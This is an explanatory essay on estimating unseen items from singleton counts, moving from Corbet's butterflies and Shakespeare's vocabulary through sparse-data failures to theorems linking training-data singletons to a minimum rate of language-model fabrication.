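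Thisted and Efron found a slope test more useful. It checks whether the ratio of observed to expected words rises or falls as the words become less rare. For Shakespeare's own writing, the slope should be close to zero. The new poem's slope was 0.8 standard errors below zero, and the slopes of the four Shakespeare poems were between 0.4 and 1.4 below. The slope for a poem by Ben Jonson was 2.1 standard errors above zero, and the slope for one by Christopher Marlowe was 4 below.

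The Claremont Shakespeare Clinic, a project on Shakespeare authorship, describes the analysis as clearly showing that the new poem could be Shakespeare's and that the comparison poems by Donne, Marlowe and Jonson could not. The result for Donne's poem is less clear, because its slope was only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The poem had 17 new words against an expected 8, but one of the genuine Shakespeare poems also had 14 against an expected 8. The test is therefore better for raising doubts about an author than for identifying one. It also assumes that a short lyric uses rare words at the same rate as a body of work made up mostly of plays.

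### A lower bound from two counts

The ecological statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the total number unseen that requires only f1 and f2. Ecologists call it Chao1. With λ defined as before, the expected number of species missed (f0), caught once and caught twice are

f0 = Σ e^(−λ), f1 = Σ λe^(−λ), f2 = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, says that the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the outer two:

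(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) × (Σ λ²e^(−λ)).

In terms of the counts this is f1² ≤ f0 × 2f2, so

f0 ≥ f1²/(2f2).

For Corbet's butterflies, the bound is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94 unseen species. This is consistent with the earlier prediction of 75, because a second two-year trip would not catch every species that the first missed.

If all species were equally common, 2f2/f1 would estimate λ, the average number of catches per species. Gale and Sampson used the same quantity, the adjusted count for singletons, to judge whether a class of nouns was open. For the butterflies it is 1.25, so the expected number of missed species would be f1/λ = 118/1.25, or about 94, and the bound would be exact. In a real population, the missed species are on average rarer than those caught once. Their λ is therefore lower, and there must be more of them than the formula gives. This bound holds for expected counts,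 so the estimate from a single sample can exceed the true number by chance.

Shakespeare's counts give a bound of about 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted's figure of 35,000 is higher because they also used counts of words that appeared three or more times. For the earlier sample of ten butterflies, with two singletons and two doubletons, the bound is one unseen species. That is correct for the meadow with one unseen species but far too low for the meadow with 200.

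### Allowing for uneven abundance

The abundance-based coverage estimator, which Chao also helped develop, tries to estimate the total itself. It sets aside the common species, usually those caught more than ten times, because they provide little information about the unseen ones. Corbet caught D = 385 species between one and ten times each, for a total of N = 1,393 butterflies. The sample coverage within this group is C = 1 − f1/N = 0.915. If the rare species were all equally common, the sample would contain 91.5% of them, so there would be D/C = 421 rare species, 36 of them unseen.

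Because rare species vary in abundance, the estimator adds (f1/C) × u, where u measures how uneven they are:

u = (D/C) × Σ r(r − 1)f_r / (N(N − 1)) − 1, or zero if this is negative.

The sum runs over r from 1 to 10. Here u is 0.44, which adds about 57 species and raises the estimate to 92, very close to Chao's bound. In simulations by Orlitsky and colleagues, the coverage-based estimator matched the true value when all species were equally common, but it did worse than averaged Good-Toulmin sums on every other population they tried.

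Linguists have more often followed Fisher and fitted a complete curve. They say word counts have a "large number of rare events", meaning that even in a very large corpus, many words appear only once or twice. They choose a formula for the distribution of word probabilities, often a version of Zipf's law, fit its parameters to the observed f1, f2 and so on, and calculate the number of unseen words from the fitted curve. Such a model can extrapolate to a corpus of any size, but a good fit to the observed words is weak evidence about the unobserved ones. Fisher's model predicted that Shakespeare would have used 4,305 words twice and 369 ten times, and the real figures are 4,343 and 364. Yet the fitted curve implies an infinite vocabulary, and Efron and Thisted wrote that the data agreed "very well with a model we know must ultimately fail". Using linear programming, they found another population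 that fitted the counts and had only 35,554 unused words.

### The log n limit

Efron and Thisted concluded that, without a fitted curve, Shakespeare's works held little information about new text more than ten times their length. Orlitsky and colleagues later proved that every sample has a similar limit. If the original sample has n observations, a suitably weighted average of Good-Toulmin sums can reliably predict the number of new items for any population, as long as the new sample is no more than about log n times as large as the original. No method can do this for every population when the new sample is much larger than that.

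Their proof of the limit relies on the difficulty of estimating the total number of items in a population. If a method could predict the number of new items far enough ahead, adding its prediction to the number already seen would estimate that total for any population without extremely rare items. This estimate would be more accurate than Wu and Pengkun Yang had already proved possible.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, calculated how quickly accuracy declines as the limit approaches. For a fixed k, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee, divided by the square of the number of new draws, is roughly n^(−2/(k+1)). The table gives the square root of this ratio, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the entries are only a rough guide.

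| New draws per original draw (k) | Worst-case error, n = 1 million | Worst-case error, n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 28% | 15% |
| 14 | 40% | 25% |

The natural logarithm of a million is about 14. At that distance, the worst-case error is around 40% of the number of new draws, compared with 50% for ignoring the sample and always guessing half that number. The natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21, so a thousand times as much data extends the reliable range by half.

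The limit describes the hardest populations, and real ones can be easier to estimate. Orlitsky and colleagues drew random words from *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. A fifth of the text was enough to estimate the number of distinct words accurately. They got similar results with consecutive words from the start of the play, and with samples of skin bacteria and American surnames.

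### Refinements since then

For predictions between a doubling of the sample and the log n limit, Eriksson replaces the coin-tossing weights with ones numerically optimised to keep the worst-case error low. The squared error they guarantee is at most six times the best possible for any method that multiplies the counts by fixed weights and adds the results.

The new weights also give more reliable margins of error. Eriksson drew samples of about 1,000 words from the word frequencies of *Hamlet* and predicted how many new words a further 5,000 would contain. Nominal 95% intervals around the new estimate included the true number 95.5% of the time. Intervals around the best version of Orlitsky and colleagues' estimator included it only 14.7% of the time, because they did not account for the estimator's bias. Eriksson's intervals do not account for bias either, and they included the true number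 only 78% of the time when 5,000 items were equally common. The older estimator was more accurate when almost no items remained unseen.

Predictions beyond the limit need an assumption about the rarest items. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) assumes that the number of distinct items grows as a power of the sample size, n^b, as Zipf's law implies for an unlimited vocabulary. Eriksson uses the same assumption but estimates b more simply, as the number of singletons divided by the number of distinct items. If the power law holds, this ratio is a good estimate of b, but not of the missing mass. The predicted number of new items is the number of distinct items seen so far multiplied by ((1 + k)^b − 1).

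For Shakespeare, b is 14,376/31,534, or 0.46. The formula predicts about 11,700 new words in an equal amount of new text, which is close to the other estimates. For ten times as much new text, it predicts about 62,600, which is 17,000 more than the nine-term average. In Eriksson's tests on real data, power-law methods were not consistently better than weighted sums, even when predicting far beyond the sample.

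Eriksson also considers items that arrive in groups, as when a naturalist nets several species on the same day. The days may be independent even if the individual catches are not. The Good-Toulmin sum still works if the groups are limited in size, but in the worst case its relative accuracy depends on the number of groups. A thousand replies from a language model, each listing 20 theorems, might be only as informative as 1,000 independent draws, not 20,000. Nobody yet has a satisfactory way to calculate prediction intervals for such data.

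The order of the data can also matter. Eriksson tried to predict how many new people would appear in a record of messages on a social network. The methods performed very differently when the messages were in their true order than when they were shuffled, which suggests that the early messages were not typical of the later ones. The counts f1, f2 and so on don't depend on order, so they cannot reveal this problem. Eriksson suggests checking for it by using the first part of the existing data to predict the number of new items in the rest.

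## Where the estimates break down in sparse data

Corbet's table covers about 2,000 butterflies and Shakespeare's works contain nearly 900,000 words, but asking a language model the same question ten times gives only ten draws. In samples that small, f1/n and Chao's bound fail in several ways. Most of these failures leave some sign in the data and can be at least partly corrected.

### Too few draws

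If we draw ten times from ten equally likely items, the missing mass averages 0.9^10, or 0.35, and the estimate f1/n averages 0.9^9, or 0.39. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an exact formula for the bias when S items are equally likely, (S − 1)^(n−1)/S^n, which comes to 0.04 here.

Chance causes more error than bias does. The standard deviation of f1/n is 0.16, and estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 each occur in about one sample in seven or eight. The estimate also tends to rise when the missing mass falls. A sample with six singletons and two doubletons gives an estimate of 0.6, but it contains eight of the ten items, so the missing mass is 0.2. A sample with two singletons and four doubletons gives 0.2 when the missing mass is 0.4. Rajaraman and colleagues give an exact formula for the average squared error at any sample size, which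 implies a typical error of 0.25 for this population.

The counts don't show when an estimate is unreliable, so we have to judge that from the sample size. Ristad left Good-Turing out of the main comparisons in *A Natural Law of Succession* because it performs poorly in small samples.

The best remedy is more draws. Failing that, we can average f1/n over many small samples. Over 100 samples like this one, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.016, though the average describes the samples as a group and not any one of them. At that point the bias of 0.04 matters more than chance, and it is worth correcting. The bias arises because an item of probability p has one factor of 1 − p too few in the expected value of f1/n. Multiplying f1/n by 1 − A supplies it approximately, where A estimates the average probability of the items seen once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing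 microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, use

A = 2f2 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2).

For ten equally likely items, the expected counts are f1 = 3.87 and f2 = 1.94. These give A = 0.1 and a corrected estimate of 0.35, which matches the true value.

### Many rare items behind a common one

Suppose one item has probability 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each. After ten draws, the missing mass and its estimate, f1/n, both average about 0.27, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14.

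The estimated number of unseen items, however, can be far too low. A typical sample contains the common item seven times and three of the rare ones once each. A bias-corrected version of Chao's formula, f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), then gives an estimate of three unseen items, when 27 are missing.

The error can't be detected from these counts, because six rare items with probability 0.05 each would often produce the same sample, and then three would be the correct answer. Finding the total, rather than a rough minimum, requires a much larger sample or other knowledge about the population.

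### No singletons, no doubletons, or nothing else

Some samples push the formulas to their limits. The table shows five samples of ten draws.

| Sample | f1 | f2 | f1/n | f1/n × (1 − A) | Chao, basic | Chao, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| One item nine times, another once | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| One item seven times, three others once | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | undefined | 3 |
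| The naturalist's butterflies | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ten different items | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | undefined | 45 |

Chao's basic formula, f1²/(2f2), divides by zero when there are no doubletons, so the bias-corrected version is the standard replacement. In that case, Chiu and Chao also replace the formula for A with 2/((n − 1)(f1 − 1) + 2), or with 1 if there are no singletons either. The correction to f1/n is too large in the second row. It reduces the estimate to zero although one draw in ten was a singleton, so plain f1/n is safer there.

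When ten draws all produce the same item, there are no singletons, so f1/n is zero, which is too confident for so few draws. An upper limit is more informative. If other items held 26% of the probability, ten draws would still all produce the same item about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so ten identical draws rule out only a missing mass above 26% at the usual 95% level. Another fix is to add 1 to the number of singletons. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) analyses a modified Good-Turing formula that does this. It gives 0.1 here, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1.

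When every draw is different, f1/n is 1, and multiplying by 1 − A lowers the estimate most in the smallest samples. For DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays, it lowers the estimated chance of another new date from 1 to 0.67. The estimate of 45 unseen items in the last row equals the number of pairs among ten draws. If none of those pairs match, the population probably has dozens of items, but a population of millions would fit the sample even better.

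### Miscounted items

The estimates depend so heavily on singletons that small recording errors can distort them. Suppose the naturalist records one of the four butterflies from species A as a new species. The number of singletons rises from two to three, f1/n from 0.2 to 0.3, and Chao's basic estimate from 1 to 2.25. If the naturalist instead records the only butterfly from species D twice, f1 falls to 1, f1/n to 0.09, and Chao's estimate to 0.17.

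False singletons are a serious problem in studies of microbes, where researchers identify species from DNA sequences. A misread sequence looks like a species nobody has seen before. Chiu and Chao examined 9,988 virus sequences from pig faeces, which appeared to contain 8,833 types. Of these, 8,025 were singletons and only 605 were doubletons. Chao's bound on the total was 62,057 types.

To estimate how many of the singletons were genuine, they discarded the observed f1 and worked backwards from the more reliable counts. The inequality behind Chao's bound also applies one step further along, where it gives

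f1 ≥ 2f2² / (3f3).

The right-hand side tends to be too low, so they add a correction that uses f4:

estimated f1 = 2f2²/(3f3) + 2f2 × (f2/(3f3) − f3/(4f4)).

The sample had 129 types seen three times and 41 seen four times, so the formula gives 2,831 singletons. That reduces the estimated total from 62,057 to 10,261 and the missing mass from 80% to 59%. Other methods for the same data gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of correction.

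A large gap between the observed and estimated numbers of singletons is a sign that some are false. For Corbet's butterflies, the same formula gives 98, fairly close to the 118 he recorded. Another sign is a singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows. In Chiu and Chao's simulations with 2,000 species, the true count eventually fell because species seen once turned up again, but the count kept rising when each draw had a 10% chance of becoming a false new species. At that error rate, f1/n cannot settle below about 0.1, however large the sample.

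The correction needs reliable values of f2, f3 and f4, which a very small sample cannot provide. It is undefined if f3 or f4 is zero. With f2 = 2, f3 = 4 and f4 = 1, it gives about −2.7 singletons. The insect study *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* had to modify the method because sparse samples could produce negative results.

Deleting all singletons also fails, because it forces f1/n to zero. Of two widely used programs for cleaning DNA data, DADA2 removes singletons and Deblur keeps them, according to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*. Two laboratories could therefore report very different totals for the same sample.

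Duplicates are harder to spot, because a singleton copied once looks like a doubleton. Eriksson mentions a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same fish. The remedy is to record only whether each dive found a species, and to treat the dive as the unit of sampling. This keeps all the information about when each species first appeared.

In text, different wordings of one answer create false singletons unless we group answers by meaning, and copied web pages hide true singletons. The best remedy for both problems is to clean the data before counting.

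### Draws that depend on one another

A naturalist working along a hedge might catch species in the order A A A B B B C C D D. No species appears only once, so f1/n is zero. But if each run of the same species comes from a single cluster, the naturalist has sampled only four clusters, each a different species, and the next cluster could easily be a fifth species.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, study this problem for Markov chains, sequences in which each draw depends only on the one before. In one of their simulations, each draw repeats the previous item with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes a fresh pick from 1.2n equally likely items. About half the draws are fresh, which leaves a missing mass of about 0.66. A draw is a singleton only if it is fresh, the next draw is also fresh, and no other fresh draw picks the same item. So f1/n averages about 0.5 ×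 0.5 × 0.66, or 0.16, and increasing n does not bring it closer to 0.66.

To fix this, they extend the leave-one-out argument by also ignoring the draws near the one set aside. With a window of w, they compare each draw only with those at least w places away. A window of 1 gives f1/n. For the hedge sequence, a window of 3 makes every draw count as new, so the estimate rises from 0 to 1.

The window should be somewhat longer than the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chain's state barely depends on where it started. With a suitable window, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by n. Ten thousand draws with a mixing time of 100 give about the same accuracy as 100 independent draws, and no method can do much better for every such chain. In the simulation above, a window of 4 left a constant error, but with a window of 8 the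 error fell as the sample grew. When 90% of draws repeated the previous item, the best window was 64.

In practice the mixing time is unknown. Pananjady and colleagues suggest comparing the first third of the sequence with the last third, because the middle third separates them. The share of draws in the last third whose items don't appear in the first third is a direct estimate of what the first third missed. They choose the shortest window whose estimate from the first third alone roughly matches that figure. This worked well except when the chain was very sticky and the sample was small.

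For passages of ordinary prose from *A Tale of Two Cities*, every window tested, including 1, gave similar errors. Word sequences are more closely linked than single words, because neighbouring sequences overlap. Chen's thesis, *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, tested f1/n on two-word and three-word sequences from a million words of news text. The estimates did not fit exactly, and Chen suspected that dependence between successive sequences was the cause.

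A window only helps with dependence between nearby draws. If every animal in a region lives in one cave, an expedition finds all of them or none. Eriksson uses this case to show that prediction is hopeless when groups can be any size, even if the expeditions are independent.

The population may also change while we sample it. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) considers an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, stores the ones that pass and retrains on the results. If the latest batch contains ten different theorems, f1/n is 1, even if all ten were already in the archive. The estimate measures variety within the batch, not how much the system has yet to discover. To find that out, one should compare new draws with the archive and count the valid ones that are not already there.

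### A limit on relative accuracy

The large-sample bound on f1/n limits the absolute error. An estimate with an absolute error of 0.005 is useful if the missing mass is 0.2 but useless if it is 0.0001. For a rare danger, we would rather know the missing mass to within, say, 10% of its value.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can achieve this for every population, however large the sample. They start with a population whose items have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They keep the first item and split each later one into a pair, giving a quarter of its probability to one member and three quarters to the other, in either order.

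Suppose a sample contains both members of every pair more common than some given pair, the first member of that pair, and nothing else. Call the given pair's total probability q. The rarer pairs together also add up to q. If the given pair's first member has a quarter of q, the missing mass is 0.75q + q = 1.75q. If it has three quarters, the missing mass is 0.25q + q = 1.25q. Both populations can produce the same sample, so any method must give the same estimate for both. Since one true value is 1.4 times the other, the estimate must be wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them.

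Mossel and Ohannessian then go through the pairs one at a time, choosing the order that makes the given method fail. This produces a single population on which the method fails at sample sizes of 13, 26, 52 and so on without end. Knowing that the population belongs to this family does not prevent the failures. The guaranteed failure rate is only about one sample in 10,000, but it never falls to zero as the sample grows. They did not try to find the highest rate they could prove.

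The estimate f1/n can be unreliable when the number of singletons stays small as the sample grows. This happens in the halving population, where f1/n jumps between 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) that the relative error of f1/n shrinks to zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit, as it does for word frequencies that follow Zipf's law.

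For other populations, we must either accept an absolute margin of error or assume that the distribution has a particular shape. For example, if we assume that each item's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous item's, the sample average gives a good estimate of that fraction. We can then calculate the probability of each item absent from the sample and add these up. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this method can reach any relative accuracy with a large enough sample, but only if the assumed shape is correct.

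### What newer estimators gain

Statisticians have found several ways to improve on f1/n for independent draws, but all of the gains are modest or come with conditions. Amichai Painsky's generalized Good-Turing estimator (2023) chooses the weights on the counts to minimise an upper bound on the average squared error. It has a better guarantee than f1/n for any population, and a separate version uses a known limit on the number of items.

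Lee and Böhme start from an exact expression for the expected missing mass. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r draws from n. Apart from a remainder that is usually negligible, the expected missing mass equals

f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − …

with expected counts throughout. The Good-Turing estimate is the first term. Using all the terms removes nearly all the bias. For ten equally likely items and ten draws, the bias falls from 0.04 to one part in ten billion.

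The full sum is still a poor estimator. If all ten draws are the same item, f10 = 1 and the only nonzero term is the last, −1, so the estimated missing mass is −100%. With nine identical draws, the estimate would be +100%. Even for the well-behaved populations in their tests, the full sum had about the same average squared error as f1/n, because nearly all of that error was due to chance.

Lee and Böhme therefore looked for a compromise. The expected missing mass can take many equivalent forms, and each suggests a different estimator. They searched among these estimators with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. Each search took about seven minutes. The table shows the results for populations of 200 items, averaged over six kinds of distribution.

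| Draws | Average squared error, relative to f1/n | Share of runs that beat f1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 88% |
| 200 | 77% | 96% |
| 400 | 84% | 96% |

The root-mean-square error was only 8–14% smaller. The search judges each candidate formula against an estimated population, which it builds from the Good-Turing and Chao estimates, so it inherits their weaknesses. On the most uneven distribution, with 100 draws, the average squared error was 3% higher than that of f1/n. A formula tuned to one population can also do much worse on another.

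Han and colleagues estimate the probability of every item, and not just the total for the unseen ones. They treat the items' expected counts as draws from an unknown distribution and find the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. Statisticians call this nonparametric maximum likelihood, because it does not assume a particular curve such as Fisher's. The estimated probability of an item seen r times then has the same form as the Good-Turing formula,

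(r + 1) × F(r + 1) / F(r),

but F(r) is the share of items that the fitted distribution predicts will appear r times, in place of the raw count f_r. The result then needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This removes the need for smoothing by hand, and an item seen more often never gets a lower probability than one seen less often.

The benchmark is an ideal method that knows the list of true probabilities but not which item has which. In the worst case, the new method's excess error over this benchmark shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), where n is the sample size, while that of a standard modified Good-Turing estimator shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/2). However, the proven bound for the new method includes the fourteenth power of a logarithm, which outweighs this advantage at any realistic sample size, so the experiments are better evidence. The new method was more accurate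 over a wide range of samples from *Hamlet*, *The Fellowship of the Ring* and United States census data. In simulations with Zipf distributions, though, Good-Turing was more accurate until the samples grew larger. The new method also assumes that we know how many possible items there are, which is often what we are trying to find out.

The paper's most useful result for sparse data came from fitting the distribution to a larger text. The distribution was fitted to the whole of *Hamlet*, then used to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's other plays from a fifth of each text. It beat the modified Good-Turing estimator on 32 of the 38 plays. On 18 of them, it also beat the new method fitted to the sample from the play itself. This approach did not work for Tolkien, so the larger text has to come from a similar source.

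## From facts seen once in training to a minimum rate of fabrication

A training corpus is a sample of what people write down, and the number of facts that occur in it exactly once helps to estimate how much it leaves out. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala proved that, under strong assumptions, this number also sets a minimum on how often a model trained on the corpus will fabricate. The proof applies to any procedure that turns a corpus into a probability for every possible document, regardless of how the model works inside, as long as those probabilities are calibrated in a particular sense.

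### A world of unconnected facts

One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't seen this written down can't work out whether it is true. Nearly all similar sentences about other people, foods and days are false.

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one such fact, that every statement in the corpus is true, and that the n documents are drawn independently from the same population. The model writes documents without a prompt, and its fabrication rate is the share of these documents that contain a false statement.

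Assuming perfect training data strengthens the case for a minimum rate of fabrication, though the assumption may seem unrealistic, because errors in the corpus would normally give the model more falsehoods to repeat. Kalai and Vempala concede that other features of real text, such as documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum.

The independence assumption is more of a problem. Developers remove duplicate text before training, which can create singletons that have nothing to do with missing facts. Suppose a corpus contains ten identical notices for every birthday in a town, so the singleton rate is zero. If the developer keeps one copy of each notice, the rate rises to 1, although no birthday is missing. Copying between websites has the opposite effect, because a fact from a single source then appears several times. Kalai and Vempala cite deduplication as a reason to expect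 singletons even in a corpus the size of the web, but singletons created this way don't support their argument.

The other assumptions concern statements absent from the corpus. Among these, false statements must greatly outnumber true ones. Given the corpus, all absent statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future documents. Nothing in the corpus then helps a model guess which absent statements are true.

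Real facts are more connected than this. If Alexa Wilkins had the tuna sandwich on Tuesday, she didn't have a different lunch that day, and she has been to Salumeria at least once. Kalai and Vempala allow some statements absent from the training data to be more likely than others, but if the most likely one is r times as likely as the average, the relevant error term in their result grows by a factor of r. When people eat the same lunch every day, r is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing about them. This is reasonable, because a model can learn the habit and guess tomorrow's lunch correctly. The theorem also leaves out arithmetic, where a model can learn rules that separate true statements from false ones.

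### Calibration over statements

Calibration usually describes how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, but Kalai and Vempala needed a version for a model that only generates text. They sort all plausible statements into groups, each containing statements the model is equally likely to produce. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of new documents from the population. Within a group, some statements may still be much more common in those documents than others.

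The miscalibration is half the sum of the differences:

miscalibration = ½ Σ |group's share of new documents − group's share of the model's output|.

The table shows three simple models trained on a corpus whose missing mass is 0.2.

| Model | Miscalibration | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats statements from the corpus, all equally often, and makes no others | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does the same 80% of the time, and otherwise picks an absent statement at random | 0 | almost 0.2 |
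| Picks any plausible statement at random | 0 | almost 1 |

A model that only repeats its corpus avoids fabrication, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass. Picking at random makes a model calibrated but useless, like a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

The definition of calibration applies to statements because calibration on single tokens has little bearing on how often a model fabricates. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on tokens, but they mostly produced gibberish, so they produced few plausible falsehoods.

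### Why a calibrated model fabricates

Suppose a million of a trillion plausible statements are true, and the missing mass of the corpus is again 0.2. The corpus contains no errors, so every false statement is absent from it. The fabrication rate is therefore the total probability the model gives to absent statements, minus the probability it gives to absent statements that are true. At most about one absent statement in a million is true, and the model cannot distinguish these from the false ones, so on average the subtracted part is at most about a millionth of the total.

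It remains to show that the model gives absent statements a total probability of about 0.2, their share of new documents. For a group made up entirely of absent statements, the match between probability and share follows directly from calibration. In a group that also contains seen statements, the total for the absent ones could fall short, because the model gives every member the same probability and so may shift some from the absent statements to the seen ones. On average, this shift is no more than the number of seen statements times the probability of a typical absent one, which here is at most a million times 0.2 divided by a trillion, or 0.0000002.

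A calibrated model therefore fabricates at about the rate of the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

The factor of 300 comes from requiring 99% confidence. The proof bounds an average, then gets a bound for nearly every case from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. The term with this factor is only 0.0003 in the imaginary world, but it is 0.82 for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. At this level of confidence, the bound therefore doesn't establish a fabrication rate above zero for birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2.

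The result applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of the training posts about lunches state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will fabricate roughly half of the posts it writes about lunches.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

People usually ask a model for a birthday, and it can reply that it doesn't know. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover questions and abstentions by comparing the task of writing valid text with that of telling valid text from errors. They published a revised version in 2026.

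To begin without questions, imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the population, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid statements. We label a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and an error otherwise. Then, for every model,

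fabrication rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, is a weaker measure of miscalibration than the earlier one. It groups all statements above the 1/E threshold and compares their total share of the model's output with their total share of the population's text.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. Each error labelled valid makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. If valid statements labelled as errors make up a share m of the population's text, they make up m/2 of the test. The share of the model's output made up of statements with probability at most 1/E must then be within δ of m. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least m − V/E − δ, must be errors. Adding the model's errors from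 both cases gives the bound.

The comparison is useful because statisticians already know what makes classification hard. A good model can tell correct spellings from wrong ones, but it can't tell a person's birthday from other dates if the training corpus doesn't contain it.

### The minimum for birthdays

When questions are included, each test item becomes a question paired with a reply, which is valid if it is either the right answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues suppose that each person's birthday is drawn at random from 365 dates, independently of everyone else's. Each time a question about someone's birthday appears in the corpus, the reply is the right date with some fixed probability and otherwise an abstention. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the corpus, however often it also appears with an abstention.

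If the corpus never gives a person's birthday, nothing in training depends on that date, so Kalai and colleagues treat it as if it were drawn after training. Suppose the trained model, used as a classifier, accepts k of the 365 dates as valid. It rejects the right date with probability (365 − k)/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365. These probabilities add up to 1, and each applies to half of the test items about this person, so the model mislabels half of those items on average, whatever k is. Across all the people whose birthdays the corpus never gives, the mislabelled share of the test is about half the missing mass. Doubling this share, as in the bound above, gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

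The result is Theorem 3 in the 2026 version. With at least 99% probability,

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

The formula contains a 2 because each question has two valid replies, and the term with ln n allows for chance. If questions have different numbers of wrong answers, the formula uses the smallest number.

The table shows the result for a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration (δ = 0). Here n is the number of training examples that involve a birthday question, not the number of documents in the corpus.

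| Training examples n | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed minimum | Maximum for a memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With fewer than about 330,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum rate of fabrication at this singleton rate. This is because the proof leaves a large margin for chance, so models trained on small corpora may still fabricate.

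Kalai and colleagues summarised the result in 2025 by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, base models should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose a corpus gives Einstein's birthday 800 times and those of 200 other people once each. Then 200 of the 201 people have their birthday stated only once, but the singleton rate is 0.20, because those are 200 of 1,000 statements. The minimum also assumes that 80% of users' birthday questions are about Einstein, matching his share of the corpus. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more fabrications.

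### A model that nearly attains the minimum

The last column of the table comes from a model that Kalai and colleagues constructed to show that the minimum can't be much higher. The model memorizes every birthday in the corpus. When asked about any person, it abstains with the same probability as in the corpus. Otherwise, it gives the right date if it has memorized that person's birthday, and picks one of the 365 dates at random if it hasn't.

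This model is perfectly calibrated, because for anyone whose birthday it lacks, the 365 equally likely dates have the correct total probability. Its random guesses are wrong 364 times out of 365, so its fabrication rate is almost exactly the missing mass. With at least 99% probability, the fabrication rate is at most the singleton rate × 364/365, plus 13/√n.

The construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem. Suppose writers who bring up a person's birthday say they don't know it in 10% of cases. When the model hasn't learned a birthday, it also says "I don't know" 10% of the time and makes up a date the other 90%. It has learned how often writers don't know a date, which is unrelated to whether the model has learned that date.

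Anyone able to read the model's probabilities could nevertheless tell which answers to withhold. A memorized date has a probability of 0.9, whereas each made-up date has a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.0025. The theorem therefore limits what a calibrated model writes when it samples replies according to its probabilities, but it doesn't rule out that the model has the information it needs to abstain.

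### Whether real models are calibrated

We have good reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the text. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for everything above the 1/E line by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is how steeply the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ isn't zero, training has missed an easy improvement, because a slight change to the factor would lower the loss.

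They suggest that an auditor could measure δ by comparing training text with text the model generates. The auditor would need text the developer had kept out of training, because a model that only recited its corpus would look calibrated against that corpus. New text would reveal a gap equal to the missing mass.

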